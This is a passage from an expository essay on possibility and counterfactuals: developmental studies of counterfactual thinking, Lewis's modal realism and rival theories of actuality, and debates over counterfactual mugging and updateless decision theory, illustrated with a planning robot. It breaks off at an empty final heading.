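A counterfactual needs a different mark from a guess, because the person considering it already knows that the situation is not actual. According to Ruth Byrne, adults who understand a counterfactual think of two situations, the facts and the alternative, and keep track of which is which. For example, the sentence "if there had been roses, there would have been lilies" describes a garden with both flowers, but it also suggests that the actual garden had neither.

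Byrne, Carlos Santamaría and Orlando Espino tested this in 2005 by timing people as they read. People were quicker to read that there were no roses and no lilies after the counterfactual than after the plain conditional "if there were roses, there were lilies". They read that there were roses and lilies equally fast after either sentence. So people seem to have thought of both possibilities after the counterfactual, but only one after the plain conditional.

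Reading times are evidence that people think of both situations, but they don't show how people mark one as unreal. The best evidence that people do mark it is that those who understand the sentence don't expect to find roses in the garden. The age at which children learn to do this depends on what counts as counterfactual reasoning. According to Redshaw and Ganea, three- and four-year-olds can work out what would happen if one part of a familiar set-up were different. The ability to imagine how the present would differ if a past event had gone another way seems to come later, at around four to six.

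### Which possibilities come to mind

The corridor robot's planner could list all 81 final rooms, but people think of only a few of their possible actions. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman reported in 2017 that adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral or irrational acts impossible than adults who had time to reflect. Phillips and his colleagues think that people first consider mostly possibilities that are likely and worth choosing, and leave out the rest before comparing any options.

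Children answer similarly. Leahy and Carey report that four- to six-year-olds tend to say that lying and fighting are impossible. Four-year-olds are as likely to say that nobody could come across a polka-dotted aeroplane as that nobody could eat lightning for dinner. The children may not understand the question as adults do. But the adults in a hurry know that people can steal, so their answers more probably reflect what came to mind first.

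This selection saves a lot of work but carries some risk. A person who never thinks of the stairs cannot use the fall as a reason to avoid them, though she may still avoid them out of habit, as a robot with a table of movements does. So even when people choose by comparing alternatives, they may not represent every alternative they do not choose.

### How far an agent gets without "maybe"

Even if Leahy and Carey are right about young children and most animals, guessing one thing at a time works well in many situations. In their example, a young chimpanzee looking for its mother can go to the place where it has most often found her. If she isn't there, it can guess again. It needs a map of the forest and a record of past meetings, but it doesn't have to mark every other place as somewhere she might be. This strategy fails when the agent must prepare before it finds out which possibility is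 actual. A waiter who has forgotten whether a customer asked for milk or cream can bring both, but only if he keeps both possibilities in mind at once.

Choosing between one's own actions may not require a "maybe" either. The robot's planner stores "the left door leads to the dock" and "the right door leads to the stairs". Both are true, so the robot can accept both as facts. "The ball will come out on the left" and "the ball will come out on the right" cannot both be true, so a child cannot accept both as facts. So a two-year-old who fails with the tube might still be able to compare what would happen if she opened each of two doors.

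These experiments cannot establish what every agent must do. They cover only a few kinds of animal with related brains, and a machine could pass the forked-tube test by following a fixed rule to cover every hole it sees. The network that plays Sokoban briefly represents two incompatible routes for one box, although nobody gave it a label for "possible". If chimpanzees and three-year-olds do lack a concept of "maybe", their behavior is evidence that an agent can find food, use tools and learn from its mistakes without one.

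## Whether other possible worlds are as real as this one

When the robot turns away from the right-hand door, its memory contains a record of a fall that does not happen in the corridor. Most people would say there is no such fall, but David Lewis believed that there are countless other worlds, and that in some of them a robot just like this one opens the right-hand door and breaks a wheel as solid as any wheel here.

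In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis defended the view that other possible worlds are as real as this one, which he called modal realism. Bricker (2014) explains in *David Lewis*, a guide to that book, that a world in this sense is a whole universe. Two things belong to the same world if some distance in space or time separates them, so our world includes the dinosaurs and the furthest galaxies. Things in other worlds have no location in our space or time and cannot affect us, so we could not see them through a telescope or reach them by spaceship.

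Each thing belongs to only one world. The robot that falls is therefore a different robot, which Lewis calls a counterpart of ours. It resembles ours closely, and its history matches our robot's until shortly before it opens the door.

Lewis needs a world for every way that a world could be. He proposes that for any arrangement of things that their shapes and sizes allow, some world contains copies of those things in that arrangement, even if the originals are in different worlds. If there is a unicorn in one world and a dragon in another, some world has a unicorn and a dragon side by side. He also proposes that for any two separate things in a world, some world has a copy of one but not the other. These rules produce an enormous number of worlds, but not all that he needs. For example, if they are applied only to worlds with three dimensions of space, they never produce a world with four.

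### What the worlds would explain

Lewis first argued for his worlds from ordinary speech. People say there are many ways things could have been, and taken literally, this means that "ways things could have been" exist. Robert Stalnaker objected that a way things could have been sounds like something abstract, such as a property, rather than a universe full of donkeys and stars. By 1986 Lewis had dropped this argument and argued instead that we should believe in the worlds because the theory is useful. Mathematicians have a similar reason to believe in sets, since accepting sets lets them interpret the whole of mathematics.

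The best-known use of possible worlds is to explain "possible" and "necessary". "There could be blue swans" means that some world has blue swans in it. "Necessarily, all swans are birds" means that in every world, all swans are birds. The words "in a world" work like "in Australia". "In Australia, all swans are black" is true if every swan there is black, whatever swans are like elsewhere. This also explains why anything that isn't possible is necessarily not so. If no world has blue swans, every world lacks them, just as every country lacks them if no country has them.

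Claims about how a particular thing could have been different are claims about its counterparts, which are things in other worlds that resemble it closely enough. "The robot could have opened the right door" means that in some world a counterpart of the robot opens the right door. How close the resemblance must be depends on what we are talking about, which may be why people disagree about how different a thing could have been.

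The theory also helps to explain "could". Yudkowsky uses the label "reachable" to explain "could" in terms of "would", and Lewis uses his nearest-world rule to explain "would" in terms of possible worlds. If we then had to define a possible world as a way things *could* be, the explanation would be circular. But Lewis defines a world using only distance, parts and logic. His theory has no impossible worlds, so he doesn't need the word "possible" to exclude them. If his worlds exist, the explanation avoids the circularity that worried Chris Leong.

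Some philosophers doubt that this explanation succeeds. *A Puzzle for Modal Realism* presents a simple argument that seems to show it fails, and points out that without it modal realists have no justification for their worlds. Jonathan Nassim, in a thesis on Lewis's theory, concludes that the theory does badly both at explaining possibility and at giving us good reason to believe it. One difficulty is that it seems possible for reality to have consisted of two spaces with no spatial relation to each other. By Lewis's definition, these would be two worlds. Since no single world contains both, he has to call the arrangement impossible.

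It is also hard to see how we could know anything about worlds that cannot affect us. Lewis answers that numbers can't affect us either, yet we know plenty about them. He thinks we need contact with things to learn facts that could have been otherwise, but not to learn necessary truths, and that truths about what is possible are necessary. This reply depends on the comparison with numbers, and many philosophers don't believe that numbers exist either.

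The most common objection is that the theory is incredible. Lewis called this "the incredulous stare" and accepted that disagreeing so badly with common sense is a serious disadvantage. He still held the theory because he thought every rival either explains less or has worse disadvantages.

### "Actual" as a word like "here"

On Lewis's view, all possible worlds are equally real, and the only thing special about ours is that we are in it. The book *The Multiverse* compares this to the position of a person in England, for whom France and Australia are just as real but "not hereabouts". When you call something actual, you are saying that it is in the same world as you. In the world where the robot fell, its owner is also right to call her broken robot actual, just as someone in Sydney is right to call Sydney "here".

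So "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference changes with who uses it. Lewis's main argument for this begins by supposing that he is wrong. Suppose that one world has a special property of actuality, and the others, though just as concrete, lack it. What a remarkable bit of luck, he writes, that the world with this property happens to be ours. Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, sets out the argument in steps:

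1. There are people in other worlds who have exactly the same experiences and other evidence as you.
2. Actuality is a property that you have and some of them lack.
3. So none of your evidence rules out that you are one of those who lack it.
4. So you don't know that you are actual.

But you do know that you are actual, and it seems absurd to doubt it. Lewis therefore rejects the second step. If "actual" works like "here", then anyone in any world who says "I am actual" is right, so none of your counterparts is mistaken.

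The people in Lewis's other worlds eat, feel pain and wonder whether they are actual, unlike Fallenstein's l-zombies, which have no experiences because nobody ever runs them. So we can't answer this argument by saying that these people never think anything and therefore can't be wrong.

Schwarz, in *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives*, explains why someone who believes in the special property can't shrug off this doubt as easily as other sceptical doubts. Some of your counterparts are brains in vats with experiences like yours, and Lewis doesn't think this refutes his theory. Accepting that you might be a brain in a vat only means accepting that even the best reasoning from evidence can lead to a false conclusion. But we are absolutely certain that our world is the actual one, and don't regard being wrong about it as even a remote possibility.

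### Adams and the true story

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, agrees with Lewis that a theory of actuality must be consistent with our knowing that we are actual. He uses this test against a theory suggested by Leibniz, that being actual is the same as being the best of all possible worlds. We can't survey all the worlds to check that ours is the best, so on that theory we couldn't know that we are actual. But Adams denies that Lewis's theory is the only one that passes this test.

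Adams also finds Lewis's theory implausible. Henry Kissinger is actual and the Wizard of Oz is not, and this doesn't seem to be merely a difference in how they are related to us. He thinks being actual is a special status that a thing has in itself.

Another of his objections concerns prediction. Suppose he writes, "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100." Many possible worlds match ours exactly until he finishes writing, and people reach Mars by 2100 in only some of them. If he writes that very sentence in all these worlds, "actually" can't mean "in the world where I am writing this", because there are many such worlds. If we say instead that the prediction is true in some of them and false in others, it has no point, because he knew that before he wrote it.

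Lewis can answer that each act of writing happens in only one world, and that the other writers are Adams's counterparts. The prediction is then about one world, even though Adams can't tell which of the matching worlds it is. This answer is consistent, but Adams thinks it misdescribes how people think of themselves. We suppose that one person has several possible futures, not that there are many people who have had identical lives so far and have one future each.

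Adams's own theory replaces possible worlds with world-stories. A world-story is a set of propositions that could all be true together and that includes one member of every contradictory pair. "There is a possible world in which the robot falls" means that some world-story includes the proposition that the robot falls. The actual world is the one whose story is entirely true.

Adams rejects the first step of Lewis's argument, that there are people in other worlds with evidence like yours. According to Adams, there are only stories in which such people exist. Feeling a pain in a merely possible world is just a matter of a certain set of propositions including the proposition that you feel one, whereas feeling a pain in the actual world is simply feeling a pain. Anyone who understands this difference is unlikely to confuse the two, so you can tell that a pain you feel is actual.

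### Bricker's absolute property

Bricker believes in concrete worlds, as Lewis did, but agrees with Adams that actuality is absolute. He therefore accepts both the first and second steps, and still has to explain how we know that we are actual.

Bricker first asks how you know that you are an individual and not a set. You can't tell from the fact that you have a location, because sets may have locations too. A baseball team is plausibly a set of players, and if they are all in New York, so is the team. You can't tell from your weight either, because nobody has shown that a set doesn't have the weight of its members. Bricker considers six answers of this kind and rejects them all. Yet you obviously do know that you aren't a set. He concludes that the concept of an individual includes the fact that you are one, along with everything of the same basic kind as you.

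He thinks the concept of actuality works in the same way. It picks out a property by reference to the person using it, but the property itself isn't relative to anyone. Similarly, we pick out water as the stuff that falls as rain and fills the rivers around us, but being H₂O isn't a relation to us. So you know you are actual as soon as you understand the word "actual", although being actual is more than being in the same world as yourself.

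In *The Way of Actuality*, Cowling applies the indexical strategy to a related doubt about how we know that we are concrete and not abstract. Cowling's answer stays closer to Lewis because it treats being concrete as relative, just as Lewis treats being actual.

Your merely possible counterparts also think "I am actual", which is awkward for Bricker's solution. On the version of the theory he prefers, merely possible things have no special property in common, so the word "actual" picks out nothing when they use it, and they are deceived. Yet they have the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning as you. Bricker can only say that they have the wrong perspective on reality and you have the right one. He calls this "epistemic chauvinism" and says he needs it elsewhere too. For example, he claims to know that no contradiction is true, even though some philosophers disagree and no argument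 would change their minds.

This comparison doesn't help much, because people who disagree about logic find different things convincing, whereas your counterpart has exactly the same thoughts as you, in the same order, and reaches the same conclusion. If that conclusion is knowledge for you and an error for your counterpart, nothing either of you could think of would show which of you has the knowledge. Lewis made a very similar objection to the special property.

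### Where the doubt comes from

In *Might I have been non-actual?*, Parsons (2013) argues that we have reason to wonder whether we are actual only if we believe there are non-actual people who are just as real as we are. Everyone agrees that you might not have been actual, since your parents might never have met. But that alone is no reason to wonder whether you *are* actual, just as it makes no sense to wonder whether you are a character in a novel.

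Ordinary scepticism is a problem whether or not other worlds exist, because everyone agrees that we might have been victims of a massive deception, and that is enough to make people ask how they know they aren't. The doubt about actuality is a problem only for modal realists, and Parsons accepts that they should respond to it by treating "actual" as an indexical.

Lewis's argument gives modal realists a good reason to understand "actual" as he does, but it gives nobody a reason to become a modal realist, because its first step assumes that other worlds exist and have people in them. For the same reason, a person's inability to doubt that she is actual doesn't show that other worlds are real.

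Parsons also considers a compromise in which every world has its own property of actuality and "actual" picks out the one that the speaker's world has. Nobody would then be deceived in thinking their own world actual. But he can't see what would make these properties all kinds of *actuality*. Bricker avoids this difficulty by having only one such property, but as a result our counterparts in other worlds are deceived when they think their worlds are actual.

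### What the meaning of a word can explain

Davis (2024), in *Actuality, indexicality, and knowledge*, argues that even if "actual" is an indexical, that doesn't explain how we know what is actual, because a sentence can be true whenever anyone uses it without the speaker knowing the fact it expresses. Suppose a programmer makes the robot print "I am in the actual world" every time it starts. The sentence is true each time, but printing it doesn't show that the robot knows anything. Similarly, a woman who wakes up in a strange room can truthfully say "I am here" without knowing where she is.

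Davis adds that other theories also make "I exist in the actual world" true whenever anyone says it. One such theory treats "the actual world" as a description, with no special reference to the speaker. So the fact that nobody can say this sentence falsely is not evidence that "actual" works like "here".

These points count against Lewis's claim that his analysis explains our knowledge, and against Bricker's use of the same idea, but they don't restore the special property. If there were concrete people in other worlds with exactly our evidence, and only some of us had the property, it would still be hard to say how we knew that we had it. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to deny that such people exist.

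### One world and many descriptions

Actualists deny that other possible worlds are as real as this one. They hold that everything there is belongs to the actual world, including possible worlds, which are abstract. For Stalnaker, a possible world is a way the whole universe might be, a kind of property, and the universe has only one of these properties. Alvin Plantinga identifies possible worlds with complete states of affairs, of which only one obtains. On both accounts, if a robot could have fallen but did not, there is a complete way for things to be in which it falls, but nothing is that way, so there is no fall.

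Parsons compares the actual world to an art gallery with infinitely many extremely detailed pictures of how the world might be. A picture of a unicorn is an actual object, but there is no actual unicorn. Parsons therefore distinguishes being actual from being *actualised*. Every picture in the gallery is actual because it hangs there. A picture is actualised if it shows the world as it really is. Whether a picture is accurate doesn't depend on who is looking, so being actualised is absolute.

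Lewis objected that if one world is absolutely actual, it seems that no other world could have been. This doesn't follow if possible worlds are like pictures in a gallery. A picture can show the gallery, with itself on the wall above a plaque reading "actualised". Many pictures can do this, but only the accurate one is right. Which picture is actualised is contingent, because different pictures show different ones as actualised.

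Stalnaker combines actualism with the view that "actual" is an indexical. He points out that even someone who believes she is the only person in existence can agree that "I" refers to whoever says it. Parsons accepts that an actualist can treat "actual" as an indexical but sees no reason why one should.

Actualism fits common sense much better than modal realism does, but Lewis argued that it also has drawbacks. If possible worlds are sets of sentences, the sets must be consistent, because a set that includes "some bachelors are married" describes no possible world. Formal logic doesn't exclude that sentence, since it contradicts the meaning of "bachelor" and not a law of logic. The actualist therefore has to require that all the sentences in a set could be true together. This requirement uses the idea of possibility, so she can't use her worlds to explain what possibility is. The same is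 true of Adams's world-stories. Many actualists accept this and take possibility as a basic notion.

A more technical difficulty arises because physics could have involved basic properties that nothing in our universe has. An actualist can write "there is a basic property that is none of the following" and list all the actual ones. But if two of these unknown properties could have exchanged roles, there would be two possibilities with the same description, because we have no name for either property. This is a gap in the theory, but it doesn't affect an agent that plans with ordinary things such as doors, batteries and stairs.

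An actualist can avoid the gap by treating worlds as simple abstract things that each represent a complete way for things to be, instead of building them out of sentences. Lewis called this view "magical", because nobody can say how something without parts represents a talking donkey, or why it *must* be actualised if a donkey talks.

Adams admits that his own theory also has unsolved problems. He needs far more propositions than any language has sentences, and he doesn't know what they are. He notes that his theory could adopt Leibniz's view that possibilities are real because God thinks them. The theory may also lead to paradox, because a world-story would seem to include the proposition that everything in that same story is true.

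Neither side has a decisive argument. Lewis explains possibility, but only by positing a vast number of universes that nobody will ever observe. Actualists avoid these universes by leaving possibility partly unexplained. Philosophers have accepted unexplained basic notions in many other areas, so one more seems easier to accept than Lewis's universes.

### If nothing could have been otherwise

Lewis treats the possible and the actual alike by holding that merely possible falls happen in other worlds. We could also remove the difference by holding that nothing is merely possible. Taillard (2024) defends this view in *Things Could Not Have Been Otherwise*. On this view, everything is necessarily as it is. Venus has no moon and could not have had one, and Socrates was a philosopher and could not have been a farmer.

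This is a stronger claim than determinism, because a determinist can agree that the past or the laws might have been different.

He argues that we have no good evidence that anything could have been otherwise. Philosophers have appealed to intuition, imagination, and facts about abilities and about what is essential to a thing as evidence. In his view, some of these appeals assume what they are supposed to show, some would establish far too many possibilities, and some concern a different kind of possibility. The trouble with imagination is that people could once imagine gold with atomic number 78 as easily as a robot opening another door, but if Kripke is right, such gold is impossible.

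A lack of evidence for mere possibilities is normally a reason to suspend judgement rather than deny that there are any, so Taillard also needs positive arguments. He claims that the standard view leads to a form of radical scepticism, and that rejecting it helps with several puzzles, including some about merely possible objects. If nothing is merely possible, nobody has to explain what a merely possible robot is. He also argues that we could keep most of our everyday talk about what could happen. This is easy to believe of epistemic possibility, since we can be ignorant of the weather in Canberra even if that weather is necessary.

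Taillard has more difficulty with "would". If the right door could not have opened, every statement about what would have happened if it had is a counterpossible, and all counterpossibles are true under Lewis's rule. Anyone who accepts Taillard's view therefore needs a way to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones for almost every decision, not just for odd cases such as squaring the circle. A theory like Sendłak's Dependence Account might provide one.

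### Does a planner need any of this?

On Lewis's view, the robot's record of the fall accurately describes what happens to a counterpart in another world. On an actualist's view, nothing matches the record, and on Taillard's, nothing could have. The robot's memory contents and the door it opens are the same whichever view is right. Experiments on rats or children can't show which is right either, since other worlds, if there are any, have no effect on this one.

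Bricker makes a similar point about people. When we think about a possible world to decide something, we always suppose that it is actual. If you ask whether you would have been better off in another job, it would be absurd to answer, "No, you would have been merely possible." Bricker thinks that our world has a special status, but he agrees that this status plays no part in such decisions.

Lewis's argument from usefulness concerns what is useful to a theorist, who can explain many things with few basic notions if she accepts possible worlds. Even if agents can't choose well without representing possible situations, that doesn't add to his argument, because the representations are useful to agents whether or not the worlds exist. The robot's record keeps it away from the stairs whether or not a counterpart falls down some other stairs.

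Agents do bear on that argument in a small way, because the robot's record can be right or wrong about what would happen behind the right door, and a complete theory should explain what makes it right. Lewis can answer that in the nearest worlds where a counterpart of the robot opens that door, it falls. This counts in favour of his theory, but an actualist can give the same answer using abstract worlds. Lewis has an advantage only if the explanation must avoid the notion of possibility entirely, and the need for planning is no reason to require that.

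Some philosophers also doubt that usefulness is evidence of truth. Bricker believes in the worlds but compares this part of Lewis's case to wishful thinking. That is a little harsh, since scientists also accept things they can't see because those things explain a lot. But those things usually make some difference to what we observe, and Lewis's worlds make none.

Bricker has a different argument for the worlds, and if it were right, an agent's representations would be enough after all to show that other worlds are real. He asks us to think about a dodecahedron (a solid with twelve faces) made of gold. He says that thinking about something is a relation, and that a relation can hold only between things that exist. So if there is no actual gold dodecahedron, we must be related to a merely possible one. Neither Meinong nor the defenders of conditions took this way out of Brentano's puzzle. It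 keeps the claim that representing is a relation between existing things, and accepts that the fall does exist.

But Bricker does not extend this argument to round squares, since he thinks impossible objects would lead to contradictions. He says that people who believe they are thinking about such an object are mistaken, and that there is nothing they are thinking about. His example is the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed for years that he was reasoning about objects that satisfied his axioms for sets. The axioms turned out to be contradictory, so no such objects existed. If Frege could reason this way without an object to think about, a robot can avoid stairs without one, so the argument doesn't show that the robot's record needs a real fall.

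Modal realism might also matter to an agent's moral choices. Adams asked what is wrong with bringing about evils if they will happen in some other world anyway. Whether or not you save a drowning child, a counterpart of yours does the opposite, so the total amount of good and evil across all the worlds seems to stay the same. Lewis replied that this is a problem only for people who think morality is about maximising the total good everywhere. Most of us care more about those close to us, and think it wrong to cause an evil even if the total doesn't change.

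Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that your act makes a difference, even to the total. Your counterpart's act is correlated with yours, but you don't cause it, just as you don't cause the predictor to fill the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought that you should treat the contents of that box as fixed and take both boxes. If you treat your counterpart's act as fixed in the same way, saving a child means that one fewer child drowns, whatever your counterpart does. The number falls from one to none if your counterpart also saves a child, and from two to one otherwise. Someone who would take only the closed box may not be able to use this reply.

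Whether other possible worlds are as real as this one could affect what an agent should do, but only through what the agent values and how it reasons about its choices. Miller points out more generally that the same ethical theory can make different actions right when combined with different theories of what exists. A planner that scored its options by the total good in all worlds would have to take a position on Lewis's theory. The corridor robot scores its options only by their effects on its own battery and wheels, so it can open the left door without taking a position on the theory.

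## Whether a choice should give weight to situations known not to be actual

An agent can usually ignore a possibility once it learns that the possibility isn't actual. The corridor robot, for example, can stop considering the fall once it is safely in its dock. In 2009 Nesov described a case in which ignoring such a possibility changes what the agent does and, in the opinion of many LessWrong users, makes it choose badly.

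*Counterfactual Mugging* describes a game run by Omega, a completely honest being that reliably predicts what people will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega comes to you, explains the game, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100. You had never heard of the game, you will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

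Before the toss, a person who would pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a person who would refuse can expect nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing, so refusing is better by $100.

Nesov rules out two easy ways of making the calculations agree. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would fine you for refusing. If the universe has branches, the coin lands tails in practically all of them, so you can't assume that another version of you received the $10,000.

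### Where planning and updating come apart

In ordinary problems the two calculations give the same advice. Suppose you plan to do *a* if a coin lands heads and *b* if it lands tails, and each act affects only what you get on its own side of the coin. Then

value of the plan = 0.5 × (what *a* gets you after heads) + 0.5 × (what *b* gets you after tails)

The best plan combines the best *a* with the best *b*. You can therefore wait until the coin lands, ignore the other side, and still choose the act you would have planned. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a general theorem of this kind. An agent's later preferences always agree with its earlier plans if and only if we can represent the agent as learning by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, possibly with a mistaken view of how its evidence arises.

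In the mugging, what you get after heads depends on *b*, the act you would choose after tails. Because *b* affects both halves of the sum, the best plan can include an act that is bad for you by the time you perform it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes what you get never depends on what you would have done after different evidence.

Plans can also conflict with later preferences when there is no predictor. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) considers people who choose a rule, before a medical trial, for which results will lead them to approve the treatment. If they compare rules by certain prominent non-Bayesian criteria, they may want to break their own rule once the results are in. A Bayesian can avoid this conflict, because it comes from how they compare rules, but still faces the conflict in the mugging.

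*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging but that involves no superhuman being. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by stating his honest belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and she then loses a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she always loses $0.25. So by hiding her low card, Alice gives up 25 cents for the sake of the situation where her card is high, even though she knows it is low. A press officer who answers "no comment"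 even when the truth is harmless follows the same policy, though unlike Alice, the press officer will face the question again.

### The case for paying

One commenter under Nesov's post asks you to imagine that the coin landed heads, and Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 but predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. The commenter says you would surely wish you were someone who pays, and concludes that if you want to be a person who does X in situation Y, you should do X when Y comes up. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed tails, so the heads case isn't the situation in question.

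Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, developed the idea into updateless decision theory in 2009, and Fallenstein gave a simplified version in *SUDT* in 2014. For each possible world *w*, the agent takes the probability *P*(*w*) that it gave this world before observing anything, and the value *U*(*w*, π) of what would happen there if it followed policy π. It then chooses the policy with the highest total of

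*P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π)

over all the worlds, and performs the act that this policy assigns to what it has actually observed. In the mugging, the total is $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing. An agent that updates would instead use its probabilities after the observation, which are 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and would get −$100 for paying.

An updateless agent uses its observations to select which part of its policy to carry out, but not to change how much weight it gives each world. Soares and Fallenstein argue that such an agent always does at least as well as one that updates, because it can choose the policy of acting as an updating agent would. An updating agent can't always imitate an updateless one. Their claim is correct if we measure success by the original probabilities, but among people whose coin landed tails, those who refuse to pay are $100 richer.

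Fallenstein's version of the mugging has much higher stakes. A coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads, and Omega asks you to choose H or T. If you choose H, humanity gets a wonderful future, and if you choose T, Omega destroys the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted your choice, then destroyed the world if you were going to choose H and saved it if you were going to choose T. The policy of choosing H leads to the good future with a probability of 1/1,000, and the policy of choosing T with a probability of 999/1,000. *SUDT* therefore recommends T, even though you know that this destroys your own world. Many people who would give up $100 to follow a good policy will hesitate here, although the reasoning is the same.

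### Might you be the prediction?

Another argument for paying relies only on situations that, for all you know, are actual. Omega may predict your answer by simulating you being told that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. If the coin landed heads, this simulation exists and has the same evidence as you. So you may be the simulation, and your answer may decide whether the real you gets $10,000. If you give this a probability of 50%, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. This assumes that a simulated person would care about the real person's money.

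Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examined how far this approach extends. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the predictor's simulation expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 by taking only the closed box rather than both, even if she counts only what her act causes. Cooper and colleagues proved that, whenever the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, the policy that looks best beforehand is among those such an agent can settle on. If the predictor's behaviour can jump, in some cases no reasonable view about where the agent might be gives this result.

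An agent of this kind can also settle on a worse policy. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and offers only $100 after heads. After heads, it simulates you twice and gives you the money only if both simulations pay. You could be either simulation or the real person, each with probability 1/3. If you assume that the others pay, paying is worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33, so you pay. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −$0.50. If you assume that the others refuse, you refuse too, which is the better policy. You can't work out which assumption to make just from thinking that you may be a simulation.

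The simulation argument depends on the claim that an actual situation and a predicted one can look the same from inside. Someone who may be a simulation doesn't know how the coin landed, so she can update on everything she knows and still pay, because the coin may have landed heads. The argument therefore doesn't show that a choice should give weight to situations known not to be actual.

But Omega might predict you without simulating you. In that case no simulated person could be mistaken about the coin, and anyone who really hears Omega's request can be sure that it landed tails. Fallenstein would still have you pay, because what your program would answer affects what Omega does after heads, even if the program is then only an l-zombie. This argument rests entirely on the value of the policy. As long as the predictor responds to your policy, it applies even if you have no doubt about the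 coin.

### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses to pay can accept both calculations. She agrees that if the coin had landed heads, her readiness to refuse would have cost her $10,000. But she doesn't see why this should matter now, since the coin didn't land heads. She knows which world she is in and cares about what happens in that world, where paying does no good.

She may also agree that she should have committed to paying if she had had the chance. According to LessWrong's reference entry *counterfactual mugging*, people generally agree about this and disagree only about what to do without such a commitment. Her position is like that of a homeowner who thinks fire insurance is a good buy but would not pay last year's premium for a policy she never took out on a house that didn't burn down.

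*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems by who gains when a person decides from an earlier standpoint. In some problems with predictors, she gets more in the situation where she is deciding. In the mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that she no longer believes exist. The success of updateless reasoning in the first kind of problem is therefore only weak evidence that she should pay Omega.

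The fact that people who pay end up richer on average also does little to settle the question. If 1,000 people each face Omega with a separate coin, and 500 of the coins land heads, the group will gain 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4.95 million if all of them are payers, and nothing if all are refusers. But this total includes the people whose coins landed heads, and the dispute is about whether someone whose coin landed tails should count heads at all. If one person were going to play 1,000 times, everyone would advise her to pay, because she would actually receive the money.

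A commenter under Nesov's post used an everyday case to make paying Omega seem natural. Only two lottery tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would repay Bob. But Bob has actually spent $100 and will still be living next door. He would also presumably have given you the winnings whether or not you were the kind of person who repays neighbours. People's willingness to repay him is therefore little evidence about whether to pay Omega.

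Chris Leong and Slepnev independently suggested a variant in which refusing costs you actual money. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900, and someone who would refuse in both gets nothing. This is a good objection to anyone who never considers what she would have done had the coin landed differently. But a person who cares only about the actual world can also pay, if she reasons that she would act the same way in both cases and that her paying is therefore evidence that she will get the $10,000.

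Another objection to paying is that there could be a being, which one commenter called No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. Being a payer is then worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) dollars and being a refuser is worth 10,000 × *p* dollars, so being a payer is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

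Nesov's side answered that Omega's existence is given in the problem. Another commenter asked why you should then use your knowledge that you have met Omega but ignore your knowledge that the coin landed tails. A consistent updateless agent would have to use neither, and would weigh both beings by its original probabilities. Those probabilities then matter a great deal, because no later observation changes the weight they give each world.

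*Embedded Agency* points out a related limit to the advice to do what your earlier self would have committed to. The advice works well if that self had already thought of every possibility, but real agents keep thinking of new ones, so an earlier self may have known too little to make all the later decisions. Someone who updates starts from what she believes now, which is simpler.

### Which worlds an agent cares about

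A reader of *SUDT* argued that the theory alone doesn't settle whether to pay. In Fallenstein's case with the biased coin, suppose you care whether your own world has a good or bad future, but not what happens in other worlds. With these preferences, Fallenstein's formula gives H, the choice that saves your own world. So an updateless agent gives weight to non-actual worlds only if it cares about them.

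Fallenstein accepted that a decision theory should take preferences as given, and that someone with these preferences should choose H, but doubted that we have them. Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie whose answers affected the real world, and found that being one would be no reason to stop caring about that world.

Dai was less sure that updateless theory gives the right answer to the mugging, because it doesn't seem to fit with ordinary selfishness. If an updateless agent is copied, both copies care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself. Dai thought this selfishness was closely related to the intuition that you should save your own world. Another reader doubted that a selfish agent would stay selfish if it could rewrite itself, since it would have to want each future copy to care only about itself. Dai replied that an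 agent might have ethical reasons for wanting this.

An intermediate position is to count benefits in a situation you know isn't actual at a fraction *k* of their normal value. The two sides of Nesov's coin were equally likely, so you should then pay if *k* × $10,000 is more than $100, or *k* is above 1%. You could think the actual world matters 50 times as much as the other one and still pay. If Omega had offered only $101, *k* would have to be above 99%. So paying in Nesov's original case doesn't commit you to giving the possible and the actual equal weight.

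### When the coin is a digit of pi

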